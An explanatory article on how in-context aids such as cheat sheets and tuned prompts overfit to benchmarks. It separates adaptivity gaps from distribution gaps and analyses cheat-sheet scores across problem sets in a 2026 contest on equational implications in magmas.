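# Overfitting of Cheat Sheets, Tuned Prompts and Prompt Libraries to a Benchmark, and How Held-Out Splits Reveal It

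## What in-context aids are, and what it means for one to overfit

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change. Most users cannot change the weights, but they can change the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. An in-context aid is any text that someone adds to the prompt to improve a frozen model's performance.

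Aids are popular because they are cheap and work on commercial models whose owners restrict or forbid further training. They can also overfit. In statistics and machine learning, where the term comes from, a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Something similar can happen when an author keeps adjusting the text of a sheet or an instruction until the score on some set of problems goes up. The result may help less on other problems, or do harm.

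### Kinds of aid

Most aids belong to one of four kinds, though the borders are loose:

- A cheat sheet is a short reference text of rules, facts or procedures that the model reads before each problem, such as a page of rules for deciding whom a pronoun refers to.
- A hand-tuned instruction is a request that someone has reworded until scores rose, such as "think step by step and put the answer alone on the last line".
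- Worked examples are solved problems placed ahead of the unsolved one, such as five school arithmetic problems with their solutions.
- A prompt library is a stored collection of prompts, lessons or skill documents for use across many tasks, such as a folder with one guide to auditing spreadsheets and another to filtering seismic data.

One kind of in-context aid can be made from another. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, gave GPT-4.1 up to 150 worked examples of a reasoning task and had it condense them into a cheat sheet. Across eight tasks, accuracy averaged 90.0% with the sheet plus two examples, 91.0% with the full set of examples, and 87.1% with eight examples. The sheet needed about a twentieth as much text as the full set. So a cheat sheet can carry real knowledge of a task. However, the test problems came from the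 same eight tasks as the examples, so the results don't show how well the sheets would work on problems selected differently.

### Accuracy, and the sets that estimate it

A distribution here is an endless supply of problems from one source, chosen by one procedure. A model's accuracy with an aid on that distribution is the probability that it answers a randomly drawn problem correctly. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so a test estimates it from a finite set of problems, with an error that shrinks as the set grows. For a true accuracy near 77%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 problems and 1.3 points with 1,000.

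The tuning set consists of the problems whose results someone used to write, revise or choose the aid. A held-out set consists of problems that had no influence on the aid, including on the choice between versions. An author who tries two versions on the held-out set and keeps the one that scores higher has turned that set into a tuning set, even without reading any of the problems.

A benchmark often comes in several splits, or separate sets of problems. A shifted split uses the same task as the tuning set, but its problems were selected differently. For example, they may be harder, or "true" may be the right answer more often.

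Finally, the no-aid baseline is the same model's score on the same split, in the same test pipeline, without the aid. The aid's gain is its score minus this baseline. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *SkillsBench*, around this comparison. They ran 87 tasks for software agents with and without skill documents, in identical task environments, on 18 pairings of a model with an agent program. Human-written documents raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Documents that the agents wrote for themselves left three pairings 8.1 to 11.5 points below their no-aid baselines, a drop that aided scores alone would not have shown.

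### Two gaps between the tuning score and the score elsewhere

Suppose an aid scores well on its tuning set and worse on a shifted split. The fall has two parts, and they call for different remedies. The split goes back to work on image classifiers by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who built new test sets for two much-used image benchmarks and asked why every classifier did worse on them. Carried over to aids, and leaving aside the random error in each test, their decomposition is:

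tuning score − shifted accuracy = (tuning score − fresh accuracy) + (fresh accuracy − shifted accuracy)

"Fresh accuracy" means accuracy on new problems from the same distribution as the tuning set. Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap. For an aid, this gap has two main sources. One is memorisation, where the text contains answers to particular tuning problems. The other is the selection effect, the amount by which chance raises the best score among many tested versions above that version's real accuracy. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a theoretical study of how far a tuned prompt's score can stray from its accuracy on unseen data, treats this gap as a central challenge of prompt optimisation. The risk of a large gap is greatest when there are few tuning problems.

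The second bracket is the distribution gap. An aid can lose no accuracy on fresh problems from its own source and still depend on that source. If most tuning problems of a certain shape have the answer "false", the rule "answer false to problems of this shape" will work on fresh problems from the same source but fail where the mix of answers is different.

In the image study, most of the drop in accuracy came from the distribution gap. Accuracy on ImageNet, the larger benchmark, fell by 11 to 14 points. But the ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and those with the highest original scores tended to lose least, which is the opposite of what years of tuning to the old test images should have produced. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They needed dozens of classifiers to infer this, because for a single classifier the distribution gap is hard to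 separate from the effect of tuning without fresh data from exactly the original source. Someone writing an aid can often measure fresh accuracy directly, by setting aside some problems at random before any tuning begins.

### An invented example

Say a shop uses a model to decide whether each customer message warrants a refund. Someone writing a cheat sheet for the model takes 100 messages from retail customers as the tuning set. Without a sheet, the model gets 60 right. The author writes twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best, with 85 right. That version contains some general refund rules and, word for word, five tuning messages the model had been getting wrong, with their answers.

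On a large set of fresh retail messages, the model scores 60% without the sheet and 77% with it. On messages from trade customers, a shifted split, it scores 55% without the sheet and 66% with it.

The score falls 19 points, from 85% to 66%. Eight of those points are the adaptivity gap. Five come from the copied answers, which don't help on fresh messages, and three from luck in picking the best of twenty versions. The other eleven points are the distribution gap. Five of them arise because the model does worse on trade messages even without a sheet, and six because the sheet's gain shrinks from 17 points on fresh retail messages to 11 on trade messages. A cross-split comparison should therefore use gains over the baseline rather than raw scores.

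### Three outcomes that look alike

Now keep the retail results and let the trade result vary.

| What the sheet does on trade messages | No-aid baseline | Score with the sheet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as much as on fresh retail messages | 55% | 72% | +17 |
| Helps less | 55% | 66% | +11 |
| Does harm | 55% | 50% | −5 |

All three scores are well below 85%, and someone who sees only the scores may call all of them overfitting, but the practical advice differs a great deal. In the top row, the sheet is as good for trade customers as for retail ones, and the only mistake was to believe the 85%. In the middle row, the shop should still use the sheet for everyone. The bottom row is the only one where the shop should stop giving the model the sheet for trade messages.

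Uneven help across tasks is weak evidence of overfitting on its own, because many untuned aids also help unevenly. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain prompt with one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning and had not been tuned to any benchmark. Asking for reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 14.7 points on a test of medical calculations and by 3.5 points on a test of finding errors in clinical notes. Some tasks leave more room for step-by-step reasoning to help. Attributing uneven help to tuning requires further evidence, such as a gain outside the tuning mix that shrinks as tuning continues, or a rule in the aid that holds only for the tuning mix.

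It is easy to claim from too little data that an aid does harm. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyzes SkillsBench, where some tasks had seemed to go worse with skill documents than without. Of 83 tasks, 30 showed a statistically significant gain and none a significant loss. With at most three trials per condition, a loss on a single task was detectable only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points. No loss was possible in 60% of the combinations of task and agent, because their baseline was zero. Some of the harm was real, though the data are too limited to identify which tasks were affected. The combinations that had looked harmful still scored 6.9 points lower with skill documents, on average, in held-out trials that were not used to select them.

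### A formal definition, and what it lets in

The most explicit definition of the problem comes from Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, a paper on automatic prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a prompt repeatedly to raise its score on a tuning set. They use the name "prompt distributional overfitting", which they trace to *Self-regulating Prompts* (2023), a study of learned prompts for a frozen image-and-text model. Write L_train(p) for the average loss of prompt p on the tuning set and L_D′(p) for its average loss on a different distribution D′. If the loss simply counts mistakes, these are error rates. The generalisation gap is

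Δ(p; D′) = L_D′(p) − L_train(p)

and prompt distributional overfitting occurs when optimisation lowers L_train(p) while Δ(p; D′) grows.

When the loss is the error rate, the growth in Δ equals the prompt's gain on the tuning set minus its gain on D′. So the definition covers every prompt that improves the tuning score by more than it improves the score on D′, even if the score on D′ doesn't fall.

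In the middle row of the table, the model made mistakes on 40% of the tuning messages and 45% of the trade messages before tuning, so Δ was 5 points. With the sheet, the error rates are 15% and 34%, and Δ is 19 points. This meets the definition, even though the sheet removed about a quarter of the mistakes on trade messages. The top row also meets it, with a Δ of 13 points, because Δ is measured from the tuning score and so includes the whole adaptivity gap. A sheet that helps all customers equally would count as distributionally overfitted because its author copied in five answers and got a bit lucky.

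The definition is therefore reasonable for flagging a possible problem, but it is poor evidence of harm. To establish harm, one has to check whether L_D′ is higher with the aid than without it. Something close to this sometimes happens. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, accuracy on harder variants of the tuning tasks fell from 42.0% with a short starting instruction to 39.8% with the prompt an optimiser made from it. They also point out that a prompt may keep doing well on held-out problems from the same source as its tuning problems while it gets worse on shifted ones. A held-out set from that source therefore cannot rule out harm on shifted problems.

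### Overfitted aid or contaminated model

People also speak of overfitting when a model saw benchmark problems, or close copies, during training, though this is usually called contamination. Contamination inflates scores through the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt does not remove the inflation.

The best-known measurement uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a public benchmark of school arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Every model received the same kind of prompt on both sets, with five worked examples from GSM8k's training portion, so the differences came from the models, not from an aid tuned for any of them.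 Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) objects that imperfect matching, or a habit of relying on GSM8k's surface conventions, would also produce a drop. Greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because people working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the GSM8k ones.

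Contamination has since been found in much stronger models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in that programming benchmark. Training can also produce a distribution gap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded equivalents of half a benchmark's problems. Accuracy on the other half rose by up to 22 points, but accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not rise.

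The no-aid baseline helps separate contamination from overfitting. Contamination raises the baseline itself, so its effect remains when the aid is removed. An overfitted aid raises the score above the baseline on the tuning set, but the gain does not carry over to held-out questions. The separation isn't perfect, because when contamination lets a model answer many questions correctly without the aid, the aid has less room to raise the score.

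### Why it matters

Readers take a benchmark score as a measure of what a model can do, but the score alone doesn't show how much an aid contributed. Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks and found that each model's best prompt beat the standard one by 6% on average, and that the ranking of models changed on five of the seven. On one reasoning test, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% when each had its best prompt. These margins are close to the measurement error. The optimisers never saw the test problems, so nothing had leaked into the prompts, though picking each model's best result afterwards introduces some selection effect. If prompts can reorder models without that exposure, a prompt tuned on the test problems themselves can have a larger effect.

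Published reports seldom give enough detail to correct for this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a score as a joint property of the model, the test software, the effort spent on getting good answers out of the model, the problems sampled and any contamination. Only 13% of the model releases and evaluation papers it audited stated that effort, although the people who coded the documents often disagreed. The size of the possible error is clearest when someone scores the same aid on several problem sets. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) reports that in a 2026 contest on equational theories, the same model with the same cheat sheet scored 99.0% on one set of problems and 56.3% on another.

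## A contest that scored cheat sheets on several problem sets

The contest behind those two scores ran in March and April 2026. Contestants wrote cheat sheets to help three fixed models answer true-or-false questions in abstract algebra. The organisers published four sets of practice problems, selected in different ways, and some contestants' sheets have scores on more than one set. The task and the sheet stay the same across sets, so a large change in score must come mostly from the choice of problems.

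### The task

A magma is a set with an operation, usually written ◇, that takes two elements of the set in order and returns an element of the same set. The integers with subtraction form a magma. So do the numbers 0 and 1 with any table that gives 0 or 1 for each of the four ordered pairs. The operation does not have to follow any other rules, so a ◇ b may differ from b ◇ a, and moving the brackets may change a result.

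An equational law is an equation between two expressions in variables and ◇. A magma satisfies the law if the equation holds for every choice of elements. The integers satisfy x ◇ y = y ◇ x when ◇ is addition, but not when it is subtraction.

One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Each contest problem gives two laws and asks whether the first implies the second. Establishing that the answer is "true" takes a proof that covers all magmas, including infinite ones, but a single magma that satisfies the first law and breaks the second is enough to establish "false".

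The law x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because the first law holds for every y, and setting y to x gives the second. This is the introductory example in SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the organisers' guide to the contest's second stage.

The law x ◇ x = x does not imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026), a paper on a program that settles whether one law implies another, gives a counterexample with two elements. On the set {0, 1}, let a ◇ b always be a. Then 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1, so the first law holds. But 0 ◇ 1 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 1, so the second fails.

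Some laws, such as x = y ◇ z, imply every other law. Once y and z are fixed, the right side is one particular element, and the law makes every x equal to it. A magma that satisfies this law therefore has only one element, and every equation holds in a one-element magma. As Kissas explains, the same argument works whenever one side of a law is a single variable that does not appear on the other side.

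Some counterexamples are larger than the one above. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the two organisers, gave a typical problem in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), the post that launched the contest: does x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w imply x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z? It does not, and the smallest counterexample has five elements. One such counterexample uses the numbers 0 to 4, with 2 ◇ 3 = 1, 1 ◇ 4 = 2 and every other result 0. Both sides of the first law then always equal 0. In the second law, when x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, the left side is 2 ◇ (3 ◇ 2) = 2 ◇ 0 = 0, and the right side is (2 ◇ 3) ◇ 4 = 1 ◇ 4 = 2. A model that tried only two- and three-element tables would find no counterexample and might well answer "true".

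Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Equational Theories Project* that no algorithm can settle every problem of this kind. A true implication always has a finite proof, in which repeated substitutions using the first law turn one side of the second law into the other. But the proof may be very long, and some false implications have only infinite counterexamples. A cheat sheet of a few pages therefore has to rely on shortcuts, and how often a shortcut works depends on the choice of problems.

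### Where the answers come from

Tao started the Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration, in September 2024. It covered the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times. These form 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, and by April 2025 the contributors had settled every pair. They wrote all the proofs and refutations in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

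About 37% of the implications are true, most of them for the same reason. Bolan and colleagues report that 1,496 of the laws, nearly a third, are equivalent to x = y, which only a one-element magma can satisfy. Each of these laws implies all 4,694, which makes about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications. Most true problems drawn at random will therefore be of this kind, so a sheet that helps a model recognise such laws will score well on a random sample. These laws can be hard to recognise. Mathematicians have proved that x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) is one of them only with a computer's help.

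The false implications vary more. Quick methods, such as trying small tables or operations of the form ax + by, refuted the vast majority. About two dozen each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

### The rules of Stage 1

Tao and Damek Davis, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, launched the contest in mid-March 2026. The SAIR Foundation hosted it and supplied the computing power. Entries to Stage 1, the cheat-sheet stage, closed on 20 April. The idea came partly from Honda and colleagues' work on condensing worked examples into a sheet. Tao wanted to measure how much of the project's 22 million results a short, readable text could convey.

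An entry was a single text of at most 10 KB, with two placeholders for each problem's laws. The models could not run code or use the internet. *SAIR Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a summary of the rules by Thakur, a contestant, also lists a limit of ten minutes per problem and a target cost below one cent. The organisers planned to choose the models by 10 April, which left contestants ten days to adapt. The final three were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, all open-weight models that anyone can download.

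Cheap models suited the purpose because they had a lot of room to improve. Tao noted that frontier systems could already solve many of the problems, while small open models did about as well as a coin toss. With a suitable prompt or cheat sheet, the small models reached 55–60%.

The size limit of ten kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, made it impossible for a cheat sheet to list 22 million answers, but left enough room to memorise a public practice set. The two laws in a problem take up roughly 40 characters, so the 100 true problems in a balanced set of 200 would fill about 4 KB. A last line could tell the model to answer "false" to everything else.

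Contestants could test drafts on the public problems in an online playground, but the final ranking used private ones. The top 1,000 entries would go on to Stage 2, which requires a proof or counterexample with each answer. The final leaderboard listed 1,061 participants, according to *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, an account by the contestant Debtirtha Saha, so nearly everyone could advance.

### The public problem sets

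The contest launched with 1,200 public problems. Tao described 1,000 as randomly selected and rather easy, and the other 200 as "hard" problems selected to resist the more obvious strategies. The public collection later consisted of four sets, which SAIR Foundation describes as follows. The fourth column gives the score of a model that answers "false" every time.

| Set | Problems | True / false | Always "false" | Organisers' note, in brief |
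|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 50% | The reference distribution |
| hard1 | 69 | 24 / 45 | 65% | Tightly packed pairs |
| hard2 | 200 | 100 / 100 | 50% | Easy patterns run out |
| hard3 | 400 | 195 / 205 | 51% | Hardest of the public sets |

The organisers must have balanced the normal set on purpose. It contains exactly 500 true implications out of 1,000, whereas a random sample of the project's results would contain about 370, because 37% of them are true. In hard1, only 35% of the answers are "true", so a sheet that only pushes the model towards "false" can look useful there. Hard1 is also so small that the standard error of a score is nearly 6 points.

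The organisers do not explain in their notes how they picked the problems in hard1, hard2 and hard3. Tao's remark about obvious strategies is the most informative statement on the subject, but he doesn't name the strategies, and he was talking about the 200 hard problems at the launch. The set now called hard2 is the same size but may not be the same set.

A rule of thumb that helps on random pairs can hurt on pairs selected to defeat obvious strategies. Suppose a rule gives the right answer on 90% of random pairs. If someone builds a hard set mostly from the remaining 10%, a model that follows the rule will get most of the hard set wrong.

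The sets do not look very different on the surface. Thakur (2026), in *Magma Implication & AI Reasoning Bottlenecks*, measured the average nesting depth of the expressions and the average number of variables:

| Set | Nesting depth | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 2.57 | 3.79 |
| hard1 | 2.36 | 3.55 |
| hard2 | 2.54 | 3.67 |
| hard3 | 2.44 | 3.48 |

Syntactic depth and variable counts are probably poor guides to which set a problem belongs to, and their averages don't explain much of what makes the hard sets hard. Thakur's conclusion that logical difficulty is the inverse of syntactic depth is too strong, since hard2 is almost as deeply nested as the normal set.

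### Thirteen cheat sheets on two sets

Contestants could volunteer their sheets for the Contributor Network, a public leaderboard with official scores on the practice sets. By the deadline it held 52 submissions, 13 of which had scores on both hard2 and hard3. Cázares tabulated these 13, all run on gpt-oss-120b. The last column below is the hard2 score minus the hard3 score.

| Cheat sheet | Contestant | hard2 | hard3 | Difference |
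|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98_hard200 | Betka | 99.0% | 56.3% | +42.7 |
| hard98_derivate_2 | Pandey | 97.0% | 55.5% | +41.5 |
| traditional_ml | Reza Jamei | 89.0% | 61.3% | +27.7 |
| combo_jack | Reza Jamei | 86.0% | 58.5% | +27.5 |
| bank_lookup_v8 | Garg | 83.0% | 70.8% | +12.2 |
| distilled-r-12 | Heath | 80.0% | 59.0% | +21.0 |
| Test 8 | Saha | 60.0% | 71.0% | −11.0 |
| Stage 1 Prompt | SimonRJ | 58.0% | 58.3% | −0.3 |
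| bank_lookup_v5 | Garg | 51.5% | 60.8% | −9.3 |
| hard3_overfitted | Woon Siang Yi | 51.0% | 81.3% | −30.3 |
| chat_v32 | Dixit | 49.5% | 68.0% | −18.5 |
| AN45c | Cázares | 48.0% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| AN38 | Cázares | 41.0% | 65.3% | −24.3 |

The sheet with the best score on hard2, 98_hard200, ranks eleventh on hard3. The best on hard3 is hard3_overfitted, whose author chose that name, and it ranks tenth on hard2. Only bank_lookup_v8 scores above 65% on both. A contestant who picked a sheet by its hard2 score would have learned almost nothing about its value on hard3. In the image study by Recht and colleagues, by contrast, the ranking barely changed.

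Most of the differences are too large to be chance. The standard error of a score is at most 3.5 points with 200 problems and 2.5 points with 400, so a difference of 9 points or more is unlikely to be luck, and ten of the thirteen differences exceed 10 points. Cázares's captions give a sample of 20 problems for the official scores of AN38 and AN45c, but 20 problems can only produce multiples of 5%, and every score in the table fits the full sets of 200 and 400. The paper's text mentions differences of up to 62.7 points, which must be a slip, because the largest in its table is 42.7.

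Cázares reads the table as a trade-off, in which improving a sheet for one set lowers its accuracy on the other. The evidence for that is weaker, because the correlation between the two columns is about −0.4, which could easily arise by chance with only thirteen sheets. At least one contestant also improved a sheet on both sets, since bank_lookup_v8 beat its earlier version, bank_lookup_v5, by 31.5 points on hard2 and 10 on hard3.

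Cázares gives 56.3% as gpt-oss-120b's official baseline without a cheat sheet on both sets. The real baselines may be a few points away from this figure, because a single run on 200 problems cannot produce 56.3%, and the paper calculates its own sheets' gains on hard3 from 59.75%, a baseline that Cázares measured separately.

Comparing the sheets with even a rough baseline shows two patterns that are hard to see in the raw differences. The two sheets that scored 97% and 99% on hard2 scored at about the baseline on hard3, so they were useless there but did little or no harm. On hard2, five of the thirteen sheets scored below the baseline, and all five had done better on hard3. Most of these losses are small enough to be due to luck or an error in the baseline. The exception is AN38, which gained 5 to 9 points on hard3 and lost about 15 on hard2. A user who knew only the hard3 result would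 have had good reason to adopt AN38, but it would have made the model worse on problems like those in hard2.

The table is weak evidence of how common overfitting was in the contest, because volunteers supplied the sheets. Someone who publishes a sheet named hard3_overfitted is probably offering it as a demonstration, and contestants who expected to win may have kept theirs private.

It is also hard to say what most of the sheets did, because the table gives only their names. "Lookup" suggests stored facts, and the "98" in 98_hard200 looks like a target score on a set of 200, but these are guesses. One exception is Heath's sheet, which Cázares describes as a decision tree over five surface features of the first law, with no mathematical content. It still reached 80.0% on hard2, so a high score there requires neither memorised answers nor algebra.

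The 99.0% is hard to interpret because both sets were public, so anyone could tune on either, and the table has no scores on fresh problems from the same source as hard2. Without such scores, nobody can tell whether the 42.7-point fall comes mainly from stored answers (an adaptivity gap) or from rules that suit only the way the organisers selected hard2 (a distribution gap).

### The private evaluation

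The final ranking combined all three models' results on private problems from three sets, called normal, hard and extra_hard. The organisers later published the leaderboard, the winning sheets and 800 evaluation problems with answers, 200 for each of the three sets and 200 for order5, a separate set with laws that use ◇ five times. In *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) ran all 800 through a program that backs each answer with a proof or counterexample in Lean. Its answers all matched the published ones, so wrong answer keys cannot explain any of the low scores.

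Saha's entry came 85th. The sheet lists nine standard magmas, each with a simple test for whether a law holds in it. If one of the nine satisfies the first law and breaks the second, the model should answer "false". Otherwise it should answer "true". Saha reports these private scores for the one sheet:

| Model | normal | hard | extra_hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.8% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
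| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 51.0% | 65.8% |

The average of the nine scores is 57.7%. On gpt-oss-120b alone, the same sheet averaged 67.2% and ranked 13th instead of 85th. The thirteen-sheet table covers only gpt-oss-120b, so a sheet that looks strong there may be mediocre on the other two models, and its worst set may also differ. Saha's sheet did worst on extra_hard with two of the models, but with Gemma it did best on that set.

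Public and private scores can be compared directly only in part. Saha's public submission, Test 8, scored 60.0% on hard2 and 71.0% on hard3. If it was a version of the final entry, which is likely but not certain, its hard3 score predicted the final entry's score on the private hard set well (74.0%) but its score on extra_hard very badly (49.7%). Saha's 77.8% on the private normal set could mean that the cheat sheet lowered accuracy, because Cázares found that gpt-oss-120b got about 92% of public normal problems right without one. The two figures come from different problems and test pipelines, so only a run without a cheat sheet on the private set would show whether the sheet helped or hurt.

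Saha reports that gpt-oss-120b had an accuracy of 49.7% and an F1 score of 66.4% on extra_hard. F1 combines true recall (the share of true problems the model gets right) with the share of its "true" answers that are correct. Thakur puts the evaluation problems at half true and half false, and on such a set a model that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The model must therefore have answered "true" to nearly every problem, and was probably not guessing at random. The likely reason is that the false problems in extra_hard seldom have a counterexample among the nine magmas on the sheet, which leaves the model with its default answer.

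Gemma, by contrast, mostly answered "false". By the same arithmetic, it answered "true" to about one normal problem in twenty and one extra_hard problem in six. Saha suggests that Gemma did best on extra_hard because a smaller model follows a fixed procedure more faithfully, and attributes its low F1 to a habit of answering "true" when in doubt. The scores don't fit the second explanation, since a model with that habit would have answered "true" much more often.

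Llama scored 31.7% on extra_hard, a balanced set of true-or-false questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. A score that far below 50% means that the model's errors were systematic, as one would expect if the organisers had selected the questions to defeat shortcuts that models tend to use. The sheet may have supplied some of those shortcuts, or Llama may use them even without it. Here too, a baseline score without the sheet would help show which.

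On the order5 set, whose five-operation laws lie outside the project's 4,694, the sheet scored 79.8% with gpt-oss-120b. This was slightly higher than its score on the private normal set, so the unfamiliar laws did not lower the score. On extra_hard, where the organisers had selected the problems differently, the score was 28 points lower.

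## How a cheat sheet's content ties it to one mix of problems

A model's score on true-or-false problems depends on its true recall, its false recall and the share t of problems whose answer is "true".

accuracy = t × true recall + (1 − t) × false recall

An unchanged sheet can lose accuracy on a new split because t is different, or because the split's true or false problems are of a kind the sheet handles worse. Which happens depends largely on the sheet's content. If the sheet pushes towards one answer, its score depends on t, while rules of thumb, stored counterexamples and lists of answers make the score depend on which problems the organisers picked.

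The contestant Cázares tuned a sheet called AN3c on hard1 and another called AN38 on hard3, then ran both on all four public sets with gpt-oss-120b:

| Set | Sheet | True recall | False recall | Accuracy | Problems run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard1 | AN3c | 66.7% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 69 |
| hard1 | AN38 | 75.0% | 37.8% | 50.7% | 69 |
| hard2 | AN3c | 50.0% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 50 |
| hard2 | AN38 | 78.0% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 200 |
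| hard3 | AN3c | 45.8% | 80.8% | 64.0% | 50 |
| hard3 | AN38 | 78.5% | 65.4% | 71.8% | 400 |
| normal | AN3c | 89.3% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 100 |
| normal | AN38 | 89.9% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 200 |

Cázares did not use the official test pipeline, so AN38's scores differ from those in the table of thirteen sheets. Without a sheet, the model's true and false recall were both about 92% on normal problems. Neither sheet helped on these problems, and only the hard sets distinguish the two.

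### A lean towards one answer

The easiest way to raise a score is to push the model towards whichever answer is more common in the tuning set. On hard1, AN3c's 78.3% is 54 correct answers, only nine more than a model would get by always answering "false". It helps to print the constant-answer score next to the others, as *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) does in a comparison of prompts for small models. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, always giving the same answer scored 61.6%, while the tested prompts scored between 76.7% and 84.7% with the model SmolLM3-3B.

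AN3c pushes the model towards "false". On hard3 without a sheet, the model got 82.6% of the true problems right but only 38.0% of the false ones, so it leaned towards "true". With AN3c, on 50 of those problems, it got 45.8% of the true ones and 80.8% of the false ones right. Recall rose by 43 points on false problems and fell by 37 points on true ones. Whether this helps overall depends on t. The next table puts these four recalls into the formula and varies only the share of true problems.

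| Share of true problems | No sheet | With AN3c | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in hard1 | 54% | 69% | +15 |
| 50% | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| 65% | 67% | 58% | −9 |

The gain disappears when about 54% of the problems are true. These figures are calculated rather than measured in tests, and the recalls behind them are rough because they come from only 50 problems. The model's recall on each class is the same in every row, yet an author who tests on mostly false problems could see a large improvement from a sheet that would harm a user whose problems are mostly true.

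It is tempting to explain AN3c's fall from 78.3% on hard1 to 60.0% on hard2 in the same way, since hard1 is 35% true and hard2 is balanced. To check, keep the recalls from hard1 and give the two classes equal weight:

0.5 × 66.7% + 0.5 × 84.4% ≈ 75.6%

The change in the share of true answers therefore explains about 3 of the 18 lost points. The rest comes from lower recall within each class. (The mix probably matters more for the sheet's gain than for its raw score. Without a sheet the model leans towards "true", so its baseline on hard1 is probably low, but only a run without the sheet on hard1 would show how low.)

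### Rules that fire on surface features

Cázares blames a block of rules in AN3c that came from tuning on hard1, where most problems are false. On hard2, the block led the model to answer "false" to about half of the true problems. This explains only part of the fall. True recall dropped by 17 points between the two sets, but false recall also dropped by 15 points, and an excessive push towards "false" would have raised it. On hard2, the rules must also have been worse at telling true problems from false ones.

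One way to measure this is to take the percentage of true problems that the model answers "true" and subtract the percentage of false problems that it answers "true". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, whatever the mix of problems, and a perfect solver scores 100. With AN3c, the model scored 51 on hard1, 27 on hard3 and 19 on hard2.

The samples are small, with only 24 true problems in each of the hard sets in these runs, so neither the drop in true recall nor the drop in false recall would be convincing alone. Some of the loss may also be an adaptivity gap, because the 78.3% comes from the same 69 hard1 problems that Cázares used to tune AN3c.

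Heath's decision tree, which uses surface features such as the number of variables in the first law, is a cleaner example. It scored 80.0% on hard2 and 59.0% on hard3. Both sets are balanced or very nearly balanced, so the share of true answers explains almost none of the 21-point difference. The features must predict the answer much better on hard2 than on hard3.

A rule can also approximate a theorem. Kissas applies the exact rule for spotting laws that force a single element, which requires one side to be a lone variable that does not occur on the other. Cázares gives a looser description of the opening test in a later sheet, AN45c, saying that the model should answer "true" if the first law has a variable that appears exactly once on one side.

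The law x = x ◇ y passes the loose test, because y appears once on the right. But the operation a ◇ b = a satisfies this law on a set of any size and breaks x ◇ y = y ◇ x, so the first law does not imply the second. A model that applies the loose test would answer "true" and be wrong. (The wording in the sheet itself may be stricter than the description.)

The loose test could still do well on random pairs, because nearly a third of the 4,694 laws do force a single element. It would do badly on a set where many of the first laws only resemble those. An author who looks only at the score on random pairs cannot tell the loose test from the sound one.

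Surface features are harmless when something else checks the answer. Kissas's program also uses them. For example, if both sides of the second law start with the same variable, the program tries to prove that the first law makes ◇ always return its left input, which would imply the second law. If the feature is misleading, the program wastes some time and tries another method. A cheat sheet in the contest had no such check, so a misleading feature led directly to a wrong answer.

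### Stored counterexamples

A sheet can also describe particular magmas for the model to try as counterexamples. A counterexample is equally valid on every split, but it helps only with the problems it refutes.

AN38, which contains a table of counterexamples, fits this pattern. True recall stayed between 75% and 79% on all three hard sets. False recall was 65.4% on hard3, the set Cázares tuned the sheet on, but 37.8% on hard1 and 25.0% on hard2, where the model answered "true" to three quarters of the false problems. The differences in false recall are too large to be chance. Without a sheet, false recall on hard3 was 38.0%, so the table and the instructions around it seem to have added 27 points there.

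The overall score shows the weakness most clearly on hard1, where the model with AN38 got 50.7% right. Answering "false" every time would have got 65%. An author who tested only on hard3 would not have seen this.

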